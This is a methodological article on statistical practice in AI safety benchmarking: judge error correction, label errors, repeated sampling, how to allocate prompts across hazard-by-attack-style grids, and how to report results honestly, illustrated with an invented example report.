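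These figures exaggerate how bad the judges are in ordinary use. To save labelling costs, the researchers used only answers that a fifth judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. Human labellers considered 78% of them harmless, so the set consists largely of answers that one judge had wrongly flagged and others were likely to flag wrongly too. In the worked example, the judge has a specificity of 97% over all 1,000 responses but 0% among the 40 it flagged. The labellers also counted partial compliance with heavy caveats as harmful, so some of the disagreement may come from judges that apply a different definition. The accuracy figures therefore can't be used in the correction formula, but they are still good evidence that a judge's errors vary between attack styles and hazards.

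Such variation can make two cells look different when their true failure rates are the same. Suppose the judge has 90% sensitivity in both cells, but raises false alarms on 1% of safe answers to plain questions and 3% of safe answers to role-play. Observed failure rates of 2% for plain questions and 4% for role-play would then both be about 1.1% after correction. A reader who saw only the observed rates would think that role-play doubles the failure rate, when it only raises the judge's false alarm rate.

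A second judge is not a reliable check on the first. The same study found requests on which the judges agreed almost unanimously but were consistently wrong according to the human labels.

#### Reusing one calibration set

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines what happens when an evaluator measures a judge's error rates once and applies them everywhere. The correction for these errors divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's J, so a small J magnifies every error in the inputs. J is 0.87 for the judge in the example. If J is 0.09, an error of one percentage point in the specificity can move the corrected rate by 11 points.

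Fiedler's real examples are exam questions rather than safety prompts. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B. Reusing calibration data across the two models produced a confident estimate in the wrong direction for one comparison. In simulations, the shared correction was worse than no correction when J differed enough between the models.

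Another method, PPI++, starts from the human labels in the cell and uses the judge only to adjust them:

estimate = human failure rate in the labelled sample + λ × (judge's rate for all responses − judge's rate in the labelled sample)

The weight λ is larger when the judge's labels track the human ones closely. Suppose people find that 1.5% of a labelled sample is unsafe, the judge flags 4.5% of that sample and 4% of the whole cell, and λ is 0.5. The estimate is then 1.5% + 0.5 × (4% − 4.5%) = 1.25%. If the judge is poor, λ is near zero and the estimate stays close to the human rate. PPI++ performed much better than the shared correction in Fiedler's simulations, but Lee and colleagues show that methods of this kind become biased if the labelled sample doesn't resemble the responses under test.

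The Rogan–Gladen correction can reuse labels from elsewhere if the tester can defend the assumption that the judge's error rates stay the same. PPI++ allows the error rates to change but needs labels for each model and cell. Because judges' error rates vary so much between attacks, a tester with few labels should at least estimate them separately for each attack style, and share estimates only between styles where they look similar.

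### Prompts in the wrong cell

A mislabelled prompt affects two cells, because it is missing from one and wrongly counted in the other. The distortion is greatest when a small cell gains prompts from a large one. In the first invented grid, the model failed on 12 of 20 role-play prompts about self-harm and 2 of 180 about fraud. If someone mislabelled 11 of the safely answered fraud prompts (6% of that cell) as self-harm, the self-harm cell would have 12 failures in 31 prompts. Its failure rate would fall from 60% to 39%, while the fraud rate would stay at about 1%.

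Prompts on the wrong subject can also make a cell look filled. If a cell needs 20 prompts to count as filled, nine on the right subject and 11 on the wrong one would be enough.

Tedeschi and colleagues sorted about 10,000 of ALERT's prompts using keyword lists, with a classifier to settle cases that matched several categories or none. They checked 100 items and found 94% accuracy. The 95% interval for the error rate is about 3% to 12%, and with roughly three items per category, the check can't show where the errors are. A 6% error rate would mean about 600 wrong labels, or 19 per category if they were spread evenly. That would be trivial for the 1,800 or so prompts on injury crimes but serious for a category of 100. The wrong labels probably cluster in related categories, such as theft and other crimes. Any attack versions made from a mislabeled prompt also keep the wrong hazard label.

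When a program applies the attack, its style is known, so the column label should be nearly free of error. Labelling styles afterwards is harder. In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, the audit that found at most a quarter of its grid covered, two experts independently placed 115 attacks in the grid's 24 cells. They chose the same cell for 86.1% of the attacks, and for 89.6% after discussion. The initial agreement gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.84, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If each attack has one correct cell, at least one expert was wrong each time they disagreed, so their average error rate before discussion was at least 7%.

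Nine of the 16 disagreements were about the technique alone, and the other seven involved different target rows. A second language model that re-sorted 200 attacks agreed with the first on the target for 94.5% of them and on the cell for 80.5%. The two models disagreed most often about whether an attack worked by persuasion or by obfuscation. These attacks came from research papers rather than benchmarks, but a benchmark prompt that combines role-play with altered spelling is hard to classify for the same reason.

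The audit also shows how much the result of a label check depends on its design. When the experts reviewed labels that the first model had proposed, one accepted 92% and the other 72%, largely because the second expected the most specific label available. People who check a benchmark's labels should therefore choose each prompt's hazard and style themselves before seeing the existing labels. Checking every prompt in the smallest cells is worthwhile, because a few mislabeled prompts do the most harm there and reading the whole cell takes only minutes.

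#### Failures that belong to another hazard

AILuminate's judge marks a response unsafe if it violates any hazard's rules, but the hazard grades assume that an unsafe response falls only under its prompt's hazard. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that this is not always true. For example, a prompt about defamation could draw a response that defames nobody but helps with a nonviolent crime. That response would lower the defamation grade and leave the grade for nonviolent crimes unchanged. A response that endorses violence against a racial group belongs under both hate and violent crimes, but counts only under the prompt's labeled hazard.

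The assumption makes scoring simpler, because annotators only have to decide whether a response is unacceptable, not why. To measure how much of each kind of harm a product produces, the judge would also have to label the hazards in each response, as Ghosh and colleagues suggest for a future version. One response can have several hazards, so the counts for each hazard could then add up to more than the number of failures.

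### One answer or several

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested how often this randomness changes whether a model refuses. Four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters each answered 876 requests from AdvBench and HarmBench 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge sorted the answers into refusal, partial compliance and full compliance.

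For Llama 3.1 8B, the label of a single answer matched the majority label of all 20 answers for 92.5% of prompts. The majority of three answers matched it for 95.1%, and the majority of ten for 97.8%, which is high partly because the ten are half of the 20. Most benchmarks use one temperature. Within a single temperature, the share of prompts where one answer matched the majority of five ranged from 98.7% at temperature 0 to 90.3% at temperature 1.

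Averaging single answers gives an unbiased estimate of a cell's average failure rate, even though a single answer mislabels 7.5% of prompts. Some prompts fail by bad luck and others pass by good luck, so the mislabeled prompts don't make the rate wrong by 7.5 percentage points. Taking the majority label for each prompt can introduce a bias. If a model gives unsafe answers to a prompt 8 times in 20, the majority label is safe, which hides a 40% failure rate. Averaging all the answers is therefore a better way to estimate a cell's failure rate.

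Instability also varied by hazard. A request counted as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers had the same label. For Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of copyright requests were unstable, but none of the 15 self-harm requests were. Larsen assigned these hazard categories by keyword, so some requests are in the wrong category.

Some of the apparent instability comes from the judge. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical answers to each of 154 prompts, but the judge labelled those answers inconsistently for nine of the prompts. For Llama, this happened with one prompt in 643. Sending some responses to the judge twice can detect the problem with few extra judge calls.

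#### Why repeated answers don't replace new prompts

A cell's failure rate varies by chance because the tester happened to choose some prompts rather than others, and because the model happened to give some answers rather than others. For n prompts with k answers each, the variance of the estimated failure rate is

variance = (variance between prompts) ÷ n + (average variance within prompts) ÷ (n × k)

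Collecting more answers per prompt shrinks only the second term. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers half the time to 20% of the possible prompts and never to the rest. Its average failure rate is 10%, the variance between prompts is 0.04, and the average variance within prompts is 0.05.

| Prompts × answers | Total answers | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 100 | 3.0 |
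| 100 × 5 | 500 | 2.2 |
| 100 × 20 | 2,000 | 2.1 |
| 500 × 1 | 500 | 1.3 |
| 2,000 × 1 | 2,000 | 0.7 |

Collecting more answers to the same 100 prompts can't bring the standard error below 2.0 points. Repeated answers behave like variants of one seed, so the formula for effective sample size applies with answers in place of variants. Here r is 0.04 ÷ 0.09, or 0.44, so five answers to each of 100 prompts give as much precision as one answer to each of 180 independent prompts. If every prompt either always failed or never did, repeated answers would add no information.

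Repeated answers are still useful when new prompts are expensive, such as when experts have to write them. They are also the only way to learn how a model behaves when a user keeps trying.

#### Any failure in k tries

The average failure rate measures the risk when a user asks once. If users can regenerate answers, a better measure is the share of prompts that produce at least one unsafe answer in k tries. In the example above, that share is 10% for one try and 19% for five, and it never exceeds 20%. If every prompt instead had a 10% chance of failing on each try, the average failure rate would still be 10%, but 41% of prompts would fail at least once in five tries and 88% in 20.

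Larsen's results are closer to the first pattern. Only 454 of the 3,504 combinations of prompt and model (13%) produced full compliance at least once in 20 answers, and for those the median number of attempts needed was two.

Counting a prompt as failed if any answer fails also gives the judge more chances to be wrong. With a false-alarm rate of 3% and independent mistakes, a perfectly safe model would appear to fail on 14% of prompts in five tries, 46% in 20 and 95% in 100. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found this pattern in Best-of-N, an attack that makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of the attacks, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flagged answers that people considered harmful. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first.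 Having a person read those answers is more reliable still.

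## Dividing a prompt budget and reporting the result

A tester with a fixed number of prompts must use fewer per cell to cover more cells. An AILuminate set has 12,000 prompts, or 500 for each of its 24 cells. The same total would give about 94 prompts to each cell of a 128-cell grid like ALERT's adversarial one. If someone crossed SALAD-Bench's 66 categories with ten attack styles, each of the 660 cells would get about 18 prompts.

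### Many cells or deep cells

The table assumes independent prompts and, in the last row, a separate sample for each model.

| | 24 cells | 128 cells | 660 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per cell | 500 | 94 | 18 |
| Chance of seeing a failure if the true rate is 1% | 99% | 61% | 17% |
| Chance of seeing a failure if the true rate is 10% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 85% |
| Upper bound after no failures | 0.6% | 3.1% | 15% |
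| 95% interval when about 10% of prompts fail | 7.7% to 12.9% | 5.1% to 17.2% | 3.1% to 32.8% |
| Failure rate that a test can tell apart from 5% | 10% | 18% | 40% |

Only the 24-cell design can show that a model fails on fewer than 1% of the requests in a cell, but if each column pools many attack styles, the results can't show which one caused a failure. With 94 prompts per cell, a tester will almost certainly notice a weakness that affects 10% of requests, but a cell with no observed failures could still have a failure rate of 3%.

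The 660-cell grid only roughly locates serious weaknesses. Suppose 40 of its cells have a true failure rate of 10% and the other 620 have a rate of 1%. About 34 of the 40 weak cells would show at least one failure, and about six would show none. About 103 of the other 620 cells would also show at least one failure.

This trade-off is less severe if every prompt has fine labels. A tester can merge the 660 cells into larger ones afterwards and make claims only where there are enough prompts. Even without merging categories, each of the ten attack styles has 1,200 prompts across all hazards. Splitting a coarse grid is harder because some of the finer combinations may have no prompts. Merging can still hide a weak cell, as it would with cannabis and tobacco in ALERT.

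Repeated answers also use up the budget, but *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) suggests that a tester may not need many. It fits a statistical model to repeated runs of a single system, and its estimates from five runs per task tracked those from 80.

### Where to put the prompts

An equal split is the easiest to explain. To estimate the average failure rate across cells as precisely as possible, however, a tester should give each cell a share of the prompts proportional to

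weight in the average × √(p(1 − p))

where p is the failure rate the tester expects. Survey statisticians call this Neyman allocation. Suppose four cells count equally and have expected rates of 1%, 1%, 10% and 40%. Out of 2,000 prompts, they would get about 200, 200, 610 and 990. The standard error of the average would fall from 0.66 percentage points under an equal split to 0.55, a gain that would otherwise take about 860 more prompts.

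This allocation gives weaker evidence about the two cells that are probably safe. Finding no failures in one of them would rule out only failure rates above 1.5%, compared with 0.6% under the equal split. The allocation is therefore better for ranking models than for claiming that a model is safe in a particular cell.

To allocate by severity, a tester first sets an acceptable failure rate for each cell. Suppose the tester wants to show a rate below 0.1% in two of 24 cells, below 1% in 18, and below 5% in the other four. If there are no failures, this takes 2 × 2,995 + 18 × 299 + 4 × 59 = 11,608 prompts. The plan fits the budget, but about half the prompts go to two cells, and a single failure in a cell can leave too little evidence to show that its rate is below the target.

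The tester also has to justify the limits. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that only 36 distinguish levels of severity. Just 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels, such as an industry standard or earlier research.

#### Testing in two stages

A tester can also use the model's early results to choose which cells to test further. Suppose that in the 660-cell grid, 630 cells have a true failure rate of 1% and 30 have a rate of 20%. The tester runs ten prompts in every cell, then divides the remaining 5,400 among the cells with at least one failure. On average, about 87 cells qualify, including 27 of the 30 with the 20% rate. Each gets about 62 more prompts, which is enough to tell a 20% rate from a 1% rate in nearly every case.

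The first-stage failure rates for these 87 cells are too high because a cell had to show a failure to qualify. Among qualifying cells with a true rate of 1%, the first-stage rate averages 10.5%. Adding the second-stage results lowers this average to 2.3%, still more than twice the true rate. The 62 second-stage prompts alone give an unbiased estimate if they come from new seeds. Rewording the requests that failed in the first stage would carry the bias into the second.

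A tester should take the grid's average from the first stage alone, which gives an unbiased estimate, and the rates of the chosen cells from the second. The true average is 1.9%. Pooling all 12,000 prompts would give about 4.1%, because the second stage concentrates on cells with high failure rates. Using second-stage rates for the 87 chosen cells and zero for the rest would give about 0.9%, because the other cells also produce some failures.

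In this example, three weak cells never reach the second stage, and the tester has only ten safe answers for each. The report should list such cells with ten prompts and an upper bound of 26%, without implying that they passed a two-stage test.

### Testing only some combinations

When a tester has no idea where the weaknesses are, spreading prompts evenly over all the cells is more likely to find one than leaving out half the cells and doubling the prompts in the rest. Suppose one unknown cell out of 660 has a failure rate of 10%. With 18 prompts in every cell, the tester has an 85% chance of seeing it fail. With 36 prompts in a random half of the cells, the chance is 49%. For a failure rate of 1%, the full grid is still slightly better, at 17% against 15%. This is because each extra prompt in a cell adds less to the chance of a discovery than the one before it.

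Partial testing makes more sense when each new combination takes a lot of work to set up, for example because an expert has to write the prompts. The tester can try to predict the missing cells from the tested ones. If each attack style raises the failure rate by the same amount for every hazard, six numbers describe a grid of four hazards and three styles: one starting rate, three differences between hazards and two differences between styles. Six well-chosen cells would then be enough to predict the other six.

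That prediction is wrong when a hazard and an attack style raise the failure rate only in combination. In the first invented grid, the model failed on 1.07% of plain questions about self-harm, 0.83% of plain questions about fraud and 1.11% of role-play prompts about fraud. The predicted rate for self-harm role-play is therefore 1.07 + 1.11 − 0.83, or 1.35%, but the observed rate was 60%. Collecting more prompts for the other three cells wouldn't reveal the problem.

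The MLCommons Jailbreak benchmark also provides some direct evidence against assuming that attacks affect all hazards equally. Attacks raised the failure rate for violent crimes more than tenfold but slightly lowered it for sexual content.

A few prompts in each omitted cell would catch the worst cases. Five prompts have a 99% chance of producing at least one failure if the cell's true failure rate is 60%, and a 92% chance if it is 40%. Putting five prompts in each of 330 omitted cells would take 1,650 prompts, about 14% of the budget.

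### What benchmark authors report

Yu and colleagues sorted their 210 benchmarks by, among other things, what each one tests and how its authors describe the limits.

| Finding | Benchmarks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly state which risks they leave uncovered | 72 | 34% |
| Acknowledge some form of uncertainty | 198 | 94% |
| Use fixed data | 186 | 89% |
| Rely mainly or only on pass/fail rates | 166 | 79% |
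| Test isolated, single-turn exchanges | 143 | 68% |

A general disclaimer is enough to count towards the 94%, so the figure is less impressive than it looks. HarmBench and AILuminate count as stating their uncovered risks, while SALAD-Bench got only a partial mark. Yu and colleagues found that benchmarks typically give a single figure without a confidence interval, but didn't count how many include one. They call their counts indicative rather than precise because people had to judge each benchmark.

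The same researchers checked AIR-Bench against 37 recommended practices and found that it fully met seven, partly met 15 and missed 15. Zeng and colleagues reported a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 between their judge and human labels, but gave the refusal rates without intervals. That is a serious omission for a benchmark with about 18 prompts in its narrowest categories.

Yu and colleagues also recommend multiplying failure rates by how often people make each kind of request. Claude 3 Haiku refused 81% of AIR-Bench's prompts for sexual content and 85% of those about violence and extremism. In WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, sexual content was about 7.5 times as common. The estimated exposure is therefore 1.15% of all queries for sexual content and 0.12% for violence. (A table in the main text swaps the two refusal rates and the two results, but the appendix has them the right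 way round.)

This calculation needs to stay separate from the failure rates. In another example, on conversations with teenagers about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time. The estimated burden of potential harm was still about 14 times as high for GPT-5.6 Sol, largely because of the assumption that far more teenagers use ChatGPT. A reader who saw only the burden might think that Claude was much safer in conversation.

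### Official guidance on statistical reporting

Official guidance from 2026 deals mainly with tests of capability, but much of it applies to safety grids. In January, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft on automated benchmarks for public comment. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers how to choose a benchmark, run it, and analyse and report the results. NIST recommends giving confidence intervals or standard errors and keeping claims within the benchmark's intended scope, according to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark* (Smith, 2026).

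NIST also advises evaluators to consider publishing item-level results alongside totals. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes this advice and recommends adding how results vary between repeated runs. For a grid, item-level results would be the most valuable disclosure, because if each item is labeled with its hazard and attack style, readers can rebuild the full table that the main benchmarks leave out.

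A single percentage can represent either of two quantities. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (February 2026) calls performance on the benchmark's own questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance on the wider population of similar questions "generalized accuracy". Generalized accuracy needs a wider interval because the choice of questions adds uncertainty. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

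The same distinction applies to failure rates. The model in the earlier example gave unsafe answers half the time to a fifth of possible prompts. With five answers to each of 100 prompts, the standard error is 1.0 percentage point for the failure rate on those 100 prompts and 2.2 points for the rate on all self-harm role-play requests. An author describing how the model handles such requests in general has to use the larger figure.

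The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include nine governments and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) in July as advice for outside evaluators. It recommends varied test items, a power analysis to check that there are enough of them, and a comparison of automated scores with human judgements on a representative sample. It does not cover refusal testing or the interpretation of results, so a safety tester has to adapt the advice.

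Singapore's guidance comes closest to a hazard-by-attack grid. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), from the media and technology regulator IMDA, recommends testing both what type of undesirable content an application produces and how easy it is to elicit, which correspond roughly to the grid's rows and columns. IMDA lets each organisation set its own safety threshold, because a medical application needs a stricter one than a general enquiry service.

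Much of this is voluntary or limited in reach. NIST's draft *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) makes evaluation results an optional field in its basic model template. The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's code for advanced AI models exempts "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated ones, from the quality standards in its third appendix, which include validity and reproducibility. The exemption is reasonable for quick checks during development, but it means a benchmark result may not meet the code's standards for a full assessment.

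### A model report for a 4-by-3 grid

The invented report below covers four hazards and three attack styles.

| Cell | Prompts | Seeds | Failures | 95% interval | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy, plain question | 300 | 300 | 3 (1%) | 0.3% to 2.9% | Filled |
| Privacy, role-play | 200 | 100 | 12 (6%) | 3.1% to 11.4% | Filled |
| Privacy, fictional story | 100 | 100 | 2 (2%) | 0.6% to 7.0% | Filled |
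| Self-harm, plain question | 300 | 300 | 0 (0%) | 0% to 1.3% | Filled |
| Self-harm, role-play | 200 | 100 | 30 (15%) | 9.9% to 22.0% | Filled |
| Self-harm, fictional story | 40 | 8 | 2 (5%) | 0.7% to 29.5% | Too few prompts and seeds |
| Fraud, plain question | 300 | 300 | 6 (2%) | 0.9% to 4.3% | Filled |
| Fraud, role-play | 200 | 100 | 8 (4%) | 1.8% to 8.8% | Filled |
| Fraud, fictional story | 100 | 100 | 1 (1%) | 0.2% to 5.4% | Filled |
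| Erotic fiction, plain question | 300 | 300 | 9 (3%) | 1.6% to 5.6% | Filled |
| Erotic fiction, role-play | 0 | 0 | – | – | Gap: no prompts written |
| Erotic fiction, fictional story | 0 | 0 | – | – | Excluded before testing: already a story |

The cell table needs a short set of notes, since a reader can't work out the rules from the counts.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Fill rule | At least 100 prompts from at least 50 seeds, set before testing |
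| Coverage | 9 of 11 cells (82%), or 9 of 12 (75%) with the excluded cell |
| Seeds | 1,708 in total, with no seed in more than one cell |
| Intervals | Wilson, using effective sample sizes and an assumed correlation of 0.5 between variants of a seed |
| Average failure rate | 3.8% with equal weights for the nine filled cells, or 3.6% by prompt |
| Judge | 91 of 2,040 responses flagged, 73 of them confirmed by people; no unsafe responses in a human check of 300 of the 1,949 that the judge passed |
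| Answers | One per prompt, at the product's default settings |
| Outside the test | Other attack styles, other languages and longer conversations |

Based on the human check, the judge's specificity is about 99%, but its sensitivity is less certain. The check found no unsafe responses among 300 that the judge had passed, but up to about 1% of all passed responses could still be unsafe, or around 19 missed failures. If all 19 were answers to plain questions about self-harm, that cell's failure rate would be 6% instead of zero. It would be sensible to put more of the human checking there, because the zero depends entirely on the judge.

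### Rewriting an inflated sentence

A developer could summarise this grid as follows:

> The benchmark comprehensively covers four hazards and three attack styles with over 2,000 prompts, and the model is 96% safe.

The numbers are correct, but "comprehensively" hides a cell with no prompts and another with only eight seeds. The 96% also makes a share of tested prompts sound like a general property of the model, and it hides the 15% failure rate for self-harm role-play. The grid supports this sentence about coverage:

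> Nine of the 11 combinations we planned to test have at least 100 prompts from 50 or more seeds. Self-harm as a fictional story has only eight seeds, and erotic fiction as role-play has no prompts.

The result needs a sentence of its own:

> The model failed on 30 of 200 role-play prompts about self-harm (15%, 95% interval 9.9% to 22.0%) and on at most 6% of the prompts in any other filled cell.
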